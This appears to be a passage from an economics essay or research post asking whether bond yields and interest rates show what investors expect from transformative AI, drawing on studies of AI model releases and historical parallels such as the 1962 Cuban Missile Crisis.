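The size of the fall is hard to believe if we take the simplest model literally. In that model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 per cent. That alone should have kept real rates well above the 1.6 per cent of late 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly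 large and look for other explanations.

Around the AI model releases, long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. A change in the odds of extinction would have left the ratio between their prices unchanged, so it was not the only cause. The shift suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the distant future.

### Why good news about AI might lower rates

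Economists have proposed several reasons why faster progress in AI could reduce interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI leads to goods that nobody can buy today at any price, a dollar may be worth more to people in the future than it is now, so they should save more.

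AI may also enrich some people at the expense of others. Blockworks, a financial news company, describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions about interest rates. In the first, people who expect AI to replace their labour rush to invest while they still can, and rates rise. In the second, the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in the second paper the gains go mainly to owners of risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may become poorer in the boom, so they save more. Chow and colleagues had argued that unequal gains would not matter much, because those who became very rich would dominate the market. Maresca's result shows that whether unequal gains matter depends on who sets the price of safe bonds.

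Two other explanations don't require anyone to expect a lower income. Wealthy households save a large share of what they gain, so an AI boom that enriches them could produce more savings than borrowers want. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, which could make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of the second effect in the price of insurance against an American default.

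Neither the S&P index nor shares in Nvidia, which makes chips for several leading AI companies, reacted consistently to the releases. If the releases had changed investors' view of the whole economy, they would probably have changed investors' view of Nvidia too. Perhaps investors had already priced in Nvidia's success, or perhaps something other than AI moved the bonds.

Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download. Averaging the two would give a smaller effect than either.

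If faster progress in AI lowers yields, low yields are not evidence that investors expect slow progress. This is a more serious problem for Chow and colleagues than any doubt about market efficiency, because it concerns the direction of the effect. But it does not refute them, because the argument from low rates concerns 30 per cent growth, and the releases may have persuaded investors to expect only somewhat better software and somewhat fewer jobs. A small boom that makes workers nervous could lower rates even if 30 per cent growth would raise them.

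The evidence is ambiguous enough that people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same study. In the first version, Andrews and Farboodi examined AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. Marginal Revolution summarised their answer to whether markets believe in transformative AI as "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moved bonds with no direct connection to AI.

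### Could anyone have predicted bond prices in October 1962?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks economists can't make predictions of this kind at all. In a comment on the original post, he asked what a fund of inflation-linked bonds would have done during the Cuban Missile Crisis if one had existed. He answered "no prediction", and expected that people would have made up a story to fit whatever happened. He gave Covid-19 as a recent example. A trader who saw the pandemic coming would still have struggled to predict real interest rates, because they depended on the Federal Reserve's response and on inflation.

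Another commenter pointed out that the post's appendix cites Finer, whose data show that Treasury yields barely moved after Kennedy's speech. Yudkowsky objected that these were nominal yields, not real ones. The commenter replied that this would matter only if the crisis had mainly changed expected inflation, which seemed implausible. Commodity prices jumped that week, which makes this explanation a little less implausible, but the rise was brief.

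Yudkowsky is right that nobody could have predicted which way interest rates would move in October 1962 without knowing which kind of war investors had in mind. But a lasting risk of extinction should raise rates at every maturity, so his example doesn't show that AI's effect on rates is equally unpredictable.

His other objection is that a trader who foresees extinction can profit only if other people come to expect it in time. Low rates would then show that traders don't expect opinion to change that way in the next few years, not that they think AI is safe. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* extends the point to a boom. An investor who bets on transformative AI ties up her money until it has little or no value to her, because she is either dead or already very rich.

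Chow and colleagues reply that every trade depends on other people eventually agreeing, so the objection would rule out betting against any wrong price. They also argue that some traders already know of the idea. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected general AI within 6 to 12 years and said it could raise growth to between 30 and 50 per cent. Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Chow and colleagues accept that the bet looks worse to someone who both doubts that markets are efficient and expects AI to overpower humanity almost overnight.

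The reply works for a boom that builds over several years, since traders would have time to collect and enjoy their profits. It is much weaker for a sudden catastrophe. The examples of Wood and Son also support it less than they seem to, because both put their investors' money into technology companies. Those investments show that some people in finance take transformative AI seriously, but they do little to move the price of a 30-year Treasury bond.

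On the forum where Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted their argument, one commenter claimed that traders have not formed any probability for transformative AI, in which case prices can't reflect one. Commenters then discussed how well investors had anticipated Covid-19. American stocks began to crash around 20 February 2020, weeks after some forum members had started to prepare for a pandemic. Another commenter defended the market, arguing that investors may have been waiting for evidence that the disease was spreading. On 21 February, at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases in a single day for the first time. Either way, the delay was only a few weeks, which would matter a great deal if the last clear warning came a few weeks before a catastrophe, but not if the danger grew over decades.

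### What the nuclear record supports

Investors tend to notice a public threat to their survival. Stocks fell the day after Kennedy's speech, and yields on Finnish bonds traded in Stockholm jumped two months before the Soviet attack. Investors have probably also noticed a danger as widely discussed as AI. But prices stayed steady in November 1983, when very few people knew that Soviet forces had gone on alert. If the most worrying evidence about AI is known only inside the companies that build it, steady prices are not good evidence that the risk is low.

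In 1962, companies in likely target cities had lower returns, which suggests that some investors also thought about who would be hit. No similar test exists for extinction by AI, because no company would be safer than another. A partial substitute is to compare bonds that mature before the expected danger with bonds that mature after it. If investors expected no risk before 2036 and a serious risk from then on, the yield on a 30-year bond should rise much more than that on a ten-year bond. But deficits and inflation fears can also widen that gap.

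The market's reaction in 1962 is a reason for caution, because stocks fell by 2.63 per cent when a rough calculation from opinion polls implies a fall of 4.5 per cent. If investors underreacted to AI in the same proportion, the three-point increase in interest rates that Chow and colleagues predict would shrink to about 1.8 points. That would still be hard to overlook, so underreaction on the scale of 1962 can't fully explain why rates were so low at the end of 2022. The increase from extinction risk alone would shrink from a third of a point to 0.2 points, which would be too small to detect.

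The record is least helpful on the most important step in the argument, whether fear of extinction raises long-term yields. No episode clearly shows long-term rates rising because people expected humanity to die out. AT&T sold long-term bonds on the morning after Kennedy's speech at nearly the yield dealers had expected before the Cuban crisis, but the crisis was too short to rule out the effect. Hendershott and Peek attributed a small rise in bill rates to fear of nuclear war, but it may have had other causes. This part of the argument therefore still depends on theory and on studies of individual patients and villagers.

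### How AI differs from a missile crisis

A danger that lasts for years should be easier to see in long-term bond yields than one that lasts for weeks. But nobody is likely to announce the danger from AI in a single televised address. If investors slowly become more worried over a decade, researchers will have to separate the effect of that worry on yields from the effects of everything else that changed, including inflation, public debt and the age of the population.

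AI also offers a large benefit, whereas the best outcome in October 1962 was a return to normal. A rise of three percentage points in long-term real rates would not be enough to show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or kill them. AI could also kill few people but leave many without jobs or savings, and fear of that outcome should lower rates. Fears that pushed yields in opposite directions made them hard to interpret during the Cold War too, and the problem may be worse for AI because the range of possible outcomes is wider.

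Experts disagree about whether AI poses a danger, whereas in 1962 nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In another survey, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. Chow and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that when investors disagree about a disaster, prices mostly reflect the views of the optimists. Low interest rates could therefore mean that investors who are sceptical of the danger hold most of the wealth.

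People who bought Belgian bonds in 1940 stood to gain if Belgium survived, so they had a financial reason to think carefully about whether it would. Investors have no similar gain to expect from correctly predicting extinction. They therefore have much stronger reasons to work out whether AI will make them rich than whether it will kill them, and interest rates are probably a better guide to the first question.
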